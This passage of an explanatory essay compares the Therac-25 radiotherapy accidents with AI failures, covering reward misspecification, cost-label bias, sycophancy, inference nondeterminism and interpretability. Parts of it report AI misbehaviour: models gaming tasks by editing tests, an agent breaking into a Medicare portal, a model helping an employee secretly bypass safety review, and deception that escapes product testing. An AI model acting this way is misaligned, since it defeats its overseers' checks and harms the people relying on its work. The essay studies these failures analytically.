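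Short reporting deadlines do not help if the definition of an incident excludes most incidents. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally has to result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it, even though the company is based in California. The sycophantic update would probably not have counted either.

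In this respect, the American rules for medical devices in 1985 were broader, since they covered malfunctions that could cause a death or serious injury, even if they had not yet done so. The rules failed because AECL did not accept that there had been a malfunction. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because its deadline runs from the developer's own discovery. However, it also requires the state to provide a way for members of the public to report incidents, so someone in Tim Still's position today would not have to rely on the company to pass on his question.

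A duty to report suspected incidents before anyone has established the cause would have covered Still's patient and OpenAI's findings of 12 August. It would also bring many false alarms, and the regulator would need enough staff to sort through them. Australia had no such duty for AI incidents in 2026. Its government is considering one, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

### Did the accidents produce lasting standards?

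In a 2025 essay on what disaster might force AI to become safer, Pike writes that the Therac-25's failures led to international standards for medical software. If so, accidents might lead to rules for AI too, though Pike would prefer that the rules come first.

The Therac-25 accidents appear to have been one reason, though not the only one, that the United States changed how it oversees medical devices. In 1990 Congress required health-care facilities to report device incidents to manufacturers and the FDA. The Kennestone injury had escaped official notice because there was no such requirement. The FDA also improved its reporting system and extended its guidelines to software. But the auditors who testified in 1989 were concerned about medical devices in general, and the medical physicists' association had set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979, years before the first overdose.

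Leveson was much less positive in 2017. She praised the FDA's initial response after the accidents were understood, but judged that the follow-through was weak and that medical software was still weakly regulated. The FDA put more emphasis on reporting accelerator accidents than on preventing them. Overdoses continued, and in some, operators could not see or react to error messages and were then blamed. She also doubted that more standards would solve the problem, because they are slow to update, companies with a commercial interest help write them, and some firms do only what a standard requires.

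Leveson's evidence counts against the idea that a bad enough accident makes an industry permanently safe. It does not show that the new rules achieved nothing, because she does not give an accident rate, and radiotherapy could have become safer per treatment while the accidents continued.

The Therac-25's last overdose also shows how little a report can achieve by itself. By January 1987 the FDA had known about the Tyler deaths for months, had declared the machine defective and was on its third round of comments on AECL's repair plan, but clinics were still using the machine. After the second Yakima patient received his overdose, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented it.

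## Are AI failures coding errors or errors in what was asked for?

Leveson and Turner called the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique" because coding errors played a part in them, although people often present them as the typical software accident. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, which state what the software should do. Someone may leave out a requirement or overlook a state that the machine or its surroundings can get into. The program can then injure people even though it does what its designers asked for.

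Leveson repeated the claim in a stronger form in 2017, writing that "nearly all" accidents involving software had come from flawed requirements. She did not give a count. Developers also catch many coding errors in testing, so the errors that survive to cause accidents will tend to be errors in the requirements. And in hindsight almost any accident looks like the result of a missing requirement. But even if "nearly all" is too strong, someone who learns about software accidents only from the Therac-25 will probably spend too much time looking for bugs.

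### One error of each kind

The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 involved a coding error. AECL wanted the program to check the turntable's position before the beam came on, but the error sometimes let the program skip the check.

The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket is a good example of a requirements error. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (De Florio, 2016) recounts that the rocket's guidance unit reused software from the Ariane 4. That software stored horizontal velocity as a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The Ariane 4 never flew fast enough to exceed that limit, but the Ariane 5 did. The number overflowed in both the main unit and the backup, which ran the same software. About forty seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

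There were other causes, but a programmer who checked this part of the code against the Ariane 4's requirements would have found nothing wrong. Someone needed to ask whether those requirements suited the faster Ariane 5.

The Therac-25 accidents also involved an error in the requirements. AECL did not require the machine to stay safe when its software went wrong, and the bugs would have done much less damage if it had. So the three overdoses that investigators traced to the code depended on both a coding error and a requirements error. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts blamed only a software error, which they consider misleading and even dangerous.

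### What a learned system is asked to do

The developers of a learned system state part of their request as a score. For a system that predicts a number, training typically looks for weights w that make the average squared error

(1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

as small as possible over n examples. Here xᵢ is the information about example i, f(xᵢ; w) is the network's prediction, and yᵢ is the answer that the developers want, called the label. If the labels measure the wrong thing, more data and better training only produce a more accurate prediction of the wrong thing.

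A system that causes harm by doing what its training rewarded therefore resembles the Ariane 5 failure more than the skipped check at Yakima. The best-documented case is probably a health-care model from the 2010s.

### A model that predicted costs instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, they use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product, which Kroll and colleagues cite as a case of poor risk perception. The researchers had the patients' health records and could also see what the model was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely can with a commercial model.

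The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. This prediction became the patient's risk score. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score would be equally ill on average:

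E[H | R, black] = E[H | R, white]

where R is the score, H is a measure of illness, and E means the average. The two sides turned out to be quite different. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

Black and white patients with the same score were not equally ill, but their later costs were nearly equal. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The model was built to predict costs rather than illness, and it predicted them well.

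Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, as well as distrust and discrimination. Lack of insurance does not explain it, because every patient in the study was insured. Suppose a white patient and a black patient each have four chronic illnesses, and next year the white patient will cost $10,000 and the black patient $8,200. A perfect predictor of costs would give the black patient the lower score, so improving the model's accuracy could not have removed the bias.

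#### Changing the label

To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

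| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of black patients in the top group. All three models look reasonable on the other measures. A developer who checked only how well they identified expensive patients would have picked the most biased one.

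The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the model's label, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were black. Choosing patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9 per cent.

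A search for bugs would not have found this problem, because the program had no relevant bug. But in one way it was easier to find than the fault at Tyler, which depended on how quickly an operator typed. Anybody who knew that the model predicted costs could have asked whether costs are a good measure of illness. However, the whole industry used costs. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted costs, so a reviewer from inside the industry might well have approved the model.

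Researchers have since looked for ways to spot a bad label with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tried a method called AEquity on the same problem and reports that it can identify the least biased of the three labels using records from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available. This is promising, though the researchers already knew which label was bad, and the method can only compare labels that somebody has thought to collect.

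### Flattery and goblins

The health-care model had one narrow task, and its data are now more than ten years old. Developers of language models ask for something much vaguer, roughly a good answer to any question, and they also have to turn that into scores.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows how the scores used to train a model can differ slightly from what its developer asked for in writing. The company's written guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy. But OpenAI also rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

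It is debatable whether this was a requirements error. If the Model Spec is the requirement, the scores are an attempt to implement it, and the mistake looks more like bad code. If the scores are the requirement, the model met it, so the error was in the requirement. Either way, a high score could not have revealed the problem.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes a case that came to light in 2026. It reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models put goblins, gremlins and other mythical creatures into their answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional style of writing. The reward was meant to identify good answers but accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures.

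The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblins. Compared with all other responses, its rate of goblin mentions was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high. The remaining third of the goblins appeared in other modes, where a feedback loop in training had spread the habit.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to mention goblins more often, and the habit was mostly harmless. It was also unusually easy to investigate, because anybody can count how often a word appears. If a reward had accidentally favoured answers that sound too certain, counting a single word would not have revealed the problem.

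More serious examples fall under specification gaming, in which a model takes actions that score well but that its developers do not want. For instance, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models in eight settings that allowed gaming. All the frontier models did it, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by between 32 and 170 per cent, so a model that gamed 10 per cent of its tasks before the training would game between 13 and 27 per cent afterwards. Because the settings were chosen to allow gaming, the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. The increase is more informative, because it suggests that training on scores makes models more inclined to pursue them.

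### Failures that are neither

Some AI failures are neither coding errors nor errors in what was asked for. The skin cancer detector that Cooper and colleagues imagine could have correct labels and correct code and still miss some cancers, because its weights capture the pattern only roughly. Ordinary software has no close equivalent, since a programmer who could write down the rule for recognising a cancer would not need to train a network.

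A single accident can also involve more than one of these categories. Uber's test car in Tempe failed to recognise a pedestrian, and then "action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers had asked for, held back the brakes.

AI failures therefore closely resemble ordinary software accidents when the label or reward was badly chosen, but only weakly when the model simply gets things wrong. The difference matters to developers because more training data may help a network that misses cancers, but it would have made the health-care model better at predicting costs, which were the badly chosen label.

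### Software in a new machine

A requirements error can also appear when nobody changes the software. The Tyler bug, which hurt nobody on the Therac-20, is an example. Leveson concludes that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because its safety depends on where people use it. Leveson and Turner add that completely rewriting the software, with a clean and simple design, may be safer in many cases.

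Manufacturers have kept treating a good record in one machine as evidence of safety in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX had already performed well in the KC-46 military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

De Florio thinks part of the problem is lost knowledge. The Ariane 4's software depended on the rocket staying below a maximum speed, but had no mechanism for recording or checking that assumption. He proposes that engineers write such assumptions down in a form a computer can check when the software moves to a new machine. On the Ariane 5, it would have been enough to compare the rocket's expected speed with the largest number the format could hold.

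This is harder to do for a general-purpose language model, which has no equivalent of the Ariane 4. Its developer trains it for many different uses, and other companies build it into products that the developer may never see. Suppose a model makes something up in one answer out of 100. In a brainstorming tool, this is a nuisance. In a tool that drafts legal documents, it may lead a lawyer to cite a case that never existed. An agent that installs software could look for a package under a made-up name that a criminal has registered. The model and its error rate are the same in all three products, so nobody can judge whether a product is safe from the error rate alone.

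The developer could publish the assumptions behind its tests, such as the languages they covered and the tools the model had. That would help, but nobody can define the range of conversations and tasks for which a model's test results still hold, whereas a rocket's speed is a single number with a known maximum.

### Faults that travel with a model

Leveson's view faces a good objection. If a model is disposed to deceive people whenever that helps it complete a task, every product built on it may inherit that disposition. It seems odd to call such a model neither safe nor unsafe and leave each customer to discover the problem.

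The Therac machines give the objection some support. The bug was in the code of both, and only the harm depended on the machine. In simplified form,

chance of harm = (chance of a bad action) × (chance that the product lets it do harm)

The circuits on the Therac-20 made the chance that the Tyler bug would injure a patient close to zero. Leveson is right that nobody can calculate the overall risk of injury without knowing the product. But the chance of a software error depends heavily on the software, and reducing that chance helps in every product that uses the software.

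The goblins are evidence that a habit rewarded in one style of chat can appear in a later model and a different product. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool.

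The differences between models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* support the same conclusion. Grok 4 and the Claude models faced the same eight settings, so the settings alone cannot explain why one model gamed them more than the others. Neither case is direct evidence about deception, because a fondness for goblins involves no deceit and a model can game a test openly.

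A disposition is also less fixed than a line of code. OpenAI says that new standing instructions mitigated much of the harm from the update that made its model flattering, even though the faulty weights were still in place. Companies that build products on a model also write their own instructions, which can improve or worsen its behavior.

Companies that build products on a model would find deception particularly hard to catch, because they learn how the model behaves in their product by testing it there, and a deceptive model might behave well during the test. A small company that adds a chatbot to its website is unlikely to detect this. The model's developer has the weights, the training records and far more staff, so it makes sense for the developer to look for deception before anybody builds on the model.

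But even a model that never misleads its users can be dangerous in the wrong product. The health-care model's cost predictions were not misleading, but health systems used them to decide who was ill. A company that wants an agent to tidy up its files has good reason to choose a model that rarely exploits loopholes in its instructions, but the company still has to decide which files the agent may delete.

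## Were the Therac-25 faults deterministic and fully diagnosed, and are those of neural networks not?

Investigators have to find out what went wrong inside a machine before they can say whether an accident came from a coding error or a bad requirement. People who contrast AI with ordinary software often say that the two differ most in whether this is possible. In their view, a program like the Therac-25's is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so engineers can repeat a failure and trace it to a line of code. They say that a neural network, by contrast, behaves unpredictably, for reasons nobody can find.

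"Deterministic and fully diagnosed" is a poor description of the Therac-25's faults. Whether they appeared depended on the timing of events, AECL's engineers repeatedly failed to reproduce them, and nobody ever explained three of the six overdoses. The contrasting description of neural networks combines several claims, and some of them are false.

### Eight seconds at Tyler

The Therac-25's computer switched rapidly between several tasks. One handled the keyboard, another moved the turntable, and a third took the treatment through its phases. The tasks communicated through shared variables, which are places in memory that more than one task can read or change.

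When an operator typed the type of beam and its energy, the keyboard task stored both in a variable two bytes long. The turntable task used one byte to decide where the turntable should go. The treatment task used the other to look up the settings for the beam. According to Leveson and Turner, who worked from AECL's description, the Tyler overdoses then happened as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray. The treatment task loaded the X-ray settings and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
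2. She reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task recorded that she had finished entering data.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line, all within the eight seconds.
4. The turntable task read the new value and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The treatment task never registered the change. It finished with the magnets, found that data entry was complete, and went ahead with the X-ray settings.

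The programmer had tried to allow for such corrections. While the magnets were being set, the program ran a short delay routine several times, and this routine checked for changes to the prescription. But it checked only if a marker showed that the magnets were still being set, and it cleared that marker at the end of its first run. After that it missed corrections, although the magnets still needed several seconds. The instruction that cleared the marker should have come after the last magnet was set, and AECL later moved it there.

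The same part of the program had a second mistake. It recorded data entry as complete once the cursor had reached the command line, even if the cursor had since moved away. The program also seems to have had no check that the turntable's position and the beam's settings belonged to the same treatment.

AECL's documents show that the whole program was open to race conditions of this kind. Its tasks shared memory with almost no coordination, and reading a variable and changing it were separate operations. One task could read a value showing it was safe to continue, and another could change that value before the first acted on it. Lecture slides from UT Austin draw the lesson that "non-deterministic multi-threading", or running several tasks at once in no fixed order, is very hard to get right.

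From the operator's point of view, the Therac-25 was non-deterministic, because two treatments that looked identical to her could end differently. The program would presumably have done the same thing each time if someone had repeated every keystroke at exactly the same moment in the computer's cycle, but no operator could do that.

### A counter in one byte

The fault at Yakima in January 1987 was simpler. While the machine waited for an operator to finish setting up, it ran a test routine several hundred times, and each run added 1 to a variable. If the variable was not zero, another part of the program checked the turntable's position.

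The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 0, so after n passes from zero the variable held

n mod 256

which is the remainder when n is divided by 256. On every 256th pass, the value was therefore zero and the program skipped the check. The operator at Yakima gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position, at the precise moment when the counter reached zero. With no turntable error on record, the program turned on the full beam while the turntable was still in the field-light position.

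A tester could easily have missed this. Suppose that one "set" command in 256 had coincided with the zero. The chance of trying the procedure 100 times and seeing nothing wrong would have been

(255/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68

or about two in three. The real odds of hitting the fault must have been much longer, because operators normally gave this command with the turntable in the field-light position. At one in 256, the clinics would have seen a great many more overdoses.

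### Reproducing the faults

After the first Tyler overdose, AECL sent an engineer from its head office and a local one. They tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce Malfunction 54, the message the operator had seen.

The second overdose, three weeks later, gave Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, much more evidence. The same operator had made the same correction and got the same message, and she remembered exactly what she had typed. She and Hager tried to repeat it at the console, and after much effort they produced the message. They worked out that the fault depended on the speed of the correction. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will.

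AECL had the code, the design documents and a Therac-25, but one of its engineers phoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce the malfunction. He produced a similar malfunction on AECL's machine only after Hager, a customer, told him to type quickly.

AECL may have seen a related problem a year earlier. Its quality control manager testified that a problem with the "cursor up" key had appeared in the machine's service mode at Kennestone and one other clinic in February or March 1985, and again that summer. Both times AECL believed it had fixed the software. Leveson and Turner could not tell whether this problem was connected to the Tyler overdoses.

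At Yakima, AECL's tests indicated that the machine was working perfectly. A better clue came from a piece of film that the operator had used for two test images and forgot to remove from under the patient before the treatment. The hospital's physicist exposed another film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the two films appeared to match. AECL still spent a week checking the hardware before it examined the software and found the counter.

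Both diagnoses therefore depended on luck as well as skill. If the second Tyler accident had happened in another town with a different operator, people might not have realised for some time that typing speed mattered.

### The three overdoses that nobody explained

AECL settled on an explanation for the Hamilton accident that was probably wrong. Three switches reported the turntable's position as a three-bit code, and the engineers saw that a single wrong bit, from a loose connection for instance, could make the code ambiguous. They wired a machine to produce the error they had assumed and found real weaknesses. A plunger meant to lock the turntable in place could extend when the turntable was far out of position, which gave the computer a second false signal.

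But the engineers had only shown what would happen if a switch failed. They never got the switch to fail by itself, and AECL's quality assurance manager later called their tests of it "inconclusive". The engineers had good reason to repair the weaknesses they found, but the repair was not evidence that a switch had caused the overdose.

Leveson and Turner point out that investigators can always blame this sort of software error on a temporary hardware fault. If a turntable is in the wrong place, a sensor may have sent the wrong signal, the program may have given the wrong command, or the motor may have stuck briefly. Once the machine is working again, nobody can tell which of these happened without a record of the computer's memory at the time, and the Therac-25 didn't keep one.

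After the 1987 accident at Yakima, Ed Miller of the FDA discussed it with AECL's quality assurance manager and noted that the same thing had probably happened at Hamilton. The two accidents and the patients' injuries were similar, so this explains Hamilton better than the switch does, but it is still a guess made eighteen months after the Hamilton accident.

Burn patterns also give a clue to the cause of Yakima's first overdose, in December 1985. Four days after the second patient's overdose, his burn developed stripes that matched the slots in a tray that held shielding in the beam. The first patient had a similar striped burn. This suggests that the turntable was in the wrong place both times, but any fault that left it there could have caused such burns, and there may have been other faults that nobody found. For the Kennestone accident, the only evidence is the injury and Tim Still's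 suspicion that the machine had failed to spread the beam.

Hager could produce the fault at will, but he could not tell from it how much radiation his patients had received, because the same keystrokes could deliver very different doses on different machines.

The FDA did not think the diagnosis was complete either. By February 1987 it knew of other defects that had not been linked to any accident. If an operator pressed "B" and then tried to edit the prescription, some of the normal editing keys could start the beam. If she entered a very low dose, the machine could replace it with a stored value without notifying her. Miller wrote later that year that the agency could not be absolutely certain it had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose. He relied on the new safety devices to prevent disasters from those that remained.

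### Does a neural network repeat its mistakes?

A neural network runs by multiplying and adding numbers, so its output is the same every time if the weights, the input and the order of the arithmetic stay the same. In that sense an image classifier is more repeatable than the Therac-25's program, whose behavior could depend on how quickly the operator typed.

Chatbots usually give varying answers because their developers want them to. The network computes a score for every fragment of text that might come next, and an ordinary program turns the scores into probabilities and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. If fragment i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

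pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible fragments. Suppose there are only two, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the first 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 100 per cent, so at a setting of 0 the program simply takes the fragment with the highest score. A language model should then give the same answer to the same question every time.

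In practice, a language model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test that sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

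The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. In a network, such a difference is normally tiny, but if two fragments have nearly the same score, it can change which one ranks higher, and all the later text then builds on that choice.

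The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip divides up its sums. The server gives the same results if all the requests arrive in the same way, but a user cannot see or control what other people are sending. Many people had assumed that the order changes because the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on such a chip 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

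When the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines took longer, and in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent with a similar method. The LMSYS version also lets users repeat answers at higher temperatures by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices.

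So the variation comes from the way companies run language models, and they can remove it if they accept the trade-off, though most do not. An investigator who reruns a bad answer on an ordinary server may well get a different one. In the Feynman test, a second run had at most a 7.8 per cent chance of matching any particular answer word for word. This matters less if the investigator wants to know whether the same error recurs, since a model can make the same mistake in different words.

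An agent is harder to replay because each step depends on what its tools return. If a website has changed since the incident, the agent may act differently even with identical weights and arithmetic. The developer therefore needs a record of everything the agent received, and many developers keep one. With that record, they can reconstruct a failure far more exactly than AECL could at Hamilton.

### Finding what triggers a failure

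Hager found the trigger of the Tyler fault without seeing the code, by changing how he typed and watching what the machine did. Researchers can study a language model in the same way, by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this method in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each, and a second model searches the responses for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then makes five to 15 changes to the prompt, one experiment at a time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. Another model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs roughly one or two dollars.

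In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program that contained a function for choosing random numbers. The function took two values, named "max" and "min", and returned

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said that it was between 2 and 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the two values "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30. Neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" also suppressed it, while "upper" and "lower" brought it back. The misleading names had evidently caused the error.

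In another investigation, a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The agent traced this behavior to a line in the model's standing instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". That finding would be very useful to a company whose product behaved this way.

These examples are among the clearest. Karvonen and colleagues think many of their explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes, so they rely on the measured effects of the changes. They also excluded behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, as when a small change in wording changed a character's name from Sarah to Anna. Such behaviour may have a cause, but nobody can yet describe it in a way that predicts anything. The Tyler fault was less erratic, since Hager could reproduce it once he knew to type quickly.

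### Looking inside the network

Knowing what triggers a failure does not show which part of the system is at fault. Hager showed AECL how to reproduce the failure at the keyboard, but AECL then had to find the mistake in its code. For neural networks, interpretability research attempts this second step. It tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings.

Its task is difficult because people specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their survey reports that researchers have worked out how small networks do certain kinds of arithmetic and have identified some of the mechanisms that language models use to continue patterns or choose the right name in a sentence. It also says that methods for understanding models have lagged behind the models' abilities.

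*Circuit Tracing* describes one of the more ambitious methods, which produces an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps that led from a prompt to an answer. Researchers train a new component to imitate part of the original network, using units whose meaning is easier for people to recognise. They substitute it for that part and follow the calculation through the resulting "replacement model". For instance, if a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers might look for a unit that represents Texas among the steps leading to "Austin".

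Anthropic (2025), which released software for making these graphs, says that they "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took. Researchers using the method in 2025 judged that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from those successes. That is impressive for a system with no written rules, but an accident investigator cannot choose which failure to explain. The graph also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model through different steps. AECL's test at Hamilton carried a similar risk, because the engineers studied a machine they had wired to fail in the way they suspected.

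Other tools read a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features that people can often label, such as "French text". Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences, and activation oracles answer questions about them. An AI agent used each tool to help it predict whether a given change to a prompt would greatly change a model's behaviour.

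None of the three tools made the agent's predictions more accurate than they were with the conversation alone. This held for two models under study and for agents from three developers. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but in other cases they missed what mattered or misled the agent. Their output often included both the behaviour and the detail that caused it, but not the link between them. The cause appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that did make a difference.

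The tools had done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret habit and then ask an agent to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of such games. Its agent can use tools that vary the prompts or tools that read and alter the model's internals, and a language model checks the agent's guesses against the known habit. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that success in these games may not carry over to habits that nobody planted. But their agent could only read the activations. Methods that change the activations and observe the effect might do better, because they test for a cause directly.

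Barez and colleagues also caution that when a tool finds a piece of information in a network, this does not show that the network used it to reach its answer. They list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the dangers of using interpretability for safety. AECL's belief that a faulty switch was to blame shows how harmful such confidence can be.

According to one criticism of AI agents made after the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, somebody may be able to work out what an agent did, but nobody can learn why by inspecting its hundreds of billions of parameters. With traditional programs, a determined investigator could usually find the source of a problem.

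The claim about parameters is right if "inspect" means reading the numbers one by one. But investigators can find at least some causes of a model's actions without looking at its weights, as in the experiments with edited prompts. A developer could rerun the agent from the step before the break-in, removing one sentence of its instructions at a time, and see when it stops trying to get in. This might take many runs, and might reveal several contributing causes or none that make sense. It is still more than AECL could do for the patients at Kennestone and Hamilton, where investigators determined what had happened too late to recover the evidence.

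### What it takes to show that a line is wrong

The Yakima counter illustrates a better version of the contrast between written code and neural networks. An engineer who sees the instruction that adds 1, and knows that the variable occupies one byte, can prove without running the machine that the program will skip the position check on every 256th pass. It is equally clear that the beam must never come on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong place, so anyone who reads the code can agree that the instruction is a mistake.

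The same kind of argument works for the Tyler fault, though it takes longer to explain. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* presents a simplified model of the Therac-25 whose safety rule fails when the operator goes back to choose the beam again. The model has four stages and four possible actions, so there are only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 conceivable steps from one stage to another, and a computer can test any of them against the rule. The paper calls the second choice of beam the exact race condition behind the accidents. That is slightly too strong, because the model has no clock and the speed of the correction was crucial at Tyler, but the analysis still produces a specific sequence of actions that violates the rule.

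Suppose researchers found all the weights responsible for Gemma's mistake about random numbers. The answer is certainly wrong, because the arithmetic gives 11 as the highest result, but it would be hard to say that any of the weights is wrong. In most programs, a value called "max" really is a maximum, so weights that connect the name with that meaning probably produce correct answers far more often than wrong ones. Nobody specified what a particular weight should be, so a researcher can only judge a different value by how it changes the model's answers, including answers to questions unrelated to random numbers.

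This difference is not absolute. In a small network that adds numbers, researchers may understand the method well enough to identify a step that fails. Written code, for its part, does not always come with a clear specification. In 1986 an FDA reviewer complained of an "apparent lack of documentation" of the Therac-25's software specifications. Without that documentation, someone who wants to show that a line is wrong may first have to work out what its programmer intended.

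Still, finding a faulty line is much more useful in practice than finding a trigger by experiment, because the line shows when else the failure will happen. Once AECL had found the counter, it knew that every machine with the same code would skip the same check, at every clinic and for every type of patient. The experiments on Gemma show that renaming two values prevents an error in one short program. It would take more experiments to find out whether the model will make a similar mistake with a function that calculates a drug dose.

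## Can a fault in a learned system be repaired, and the repair checked?

Once AECL had found the counter behind the 1987 Yakima overdose, it had to change only one instruction, so that the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1 to it. AECL's small repairs did not make the Therac-25 safe, however. A neural network has no such instruction to change, so developers usually repair it with more training and then have to find out what else the training changed.

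### From electrical tape to a new circuit

On 15 April 1986, four days after the second Tyler overdose, AECL wrote to every clinic with a Therac-25 and told staff not to use the cursor-up key "for editing or any other purpose". Staff had to remove the key's cap and tape its switch open. An operator who made a typing mistake had to reset the machine and re-enter the whole prescription.

This was a sensible stopgap, but Leveson and Turner report that the letter gave no reason for disabling the key. Operators who didn't know that using the key could kill a patient had little reason to leave the tape on. The FDA complained that the letter mentioned neither the defect nor the hazard, and that it implied the inconvenience to operators mattered more than the need to disable the key. On 2 May the agency declared the machine defective and told AECL to send another letter.

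AECL also corrected the two coding mistakes behind the Tyler overdoses. It moved the misplaced instruction and added a variable to record that the cursor had left the command line. The second correction gave the program's tasks one more variable to share, even though badly coordinated sharing of variables had caused the overdoses.

The FDA required a full corrective action plan, which went through five revisions.

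| Date | What AECL submitted |
|---|---|
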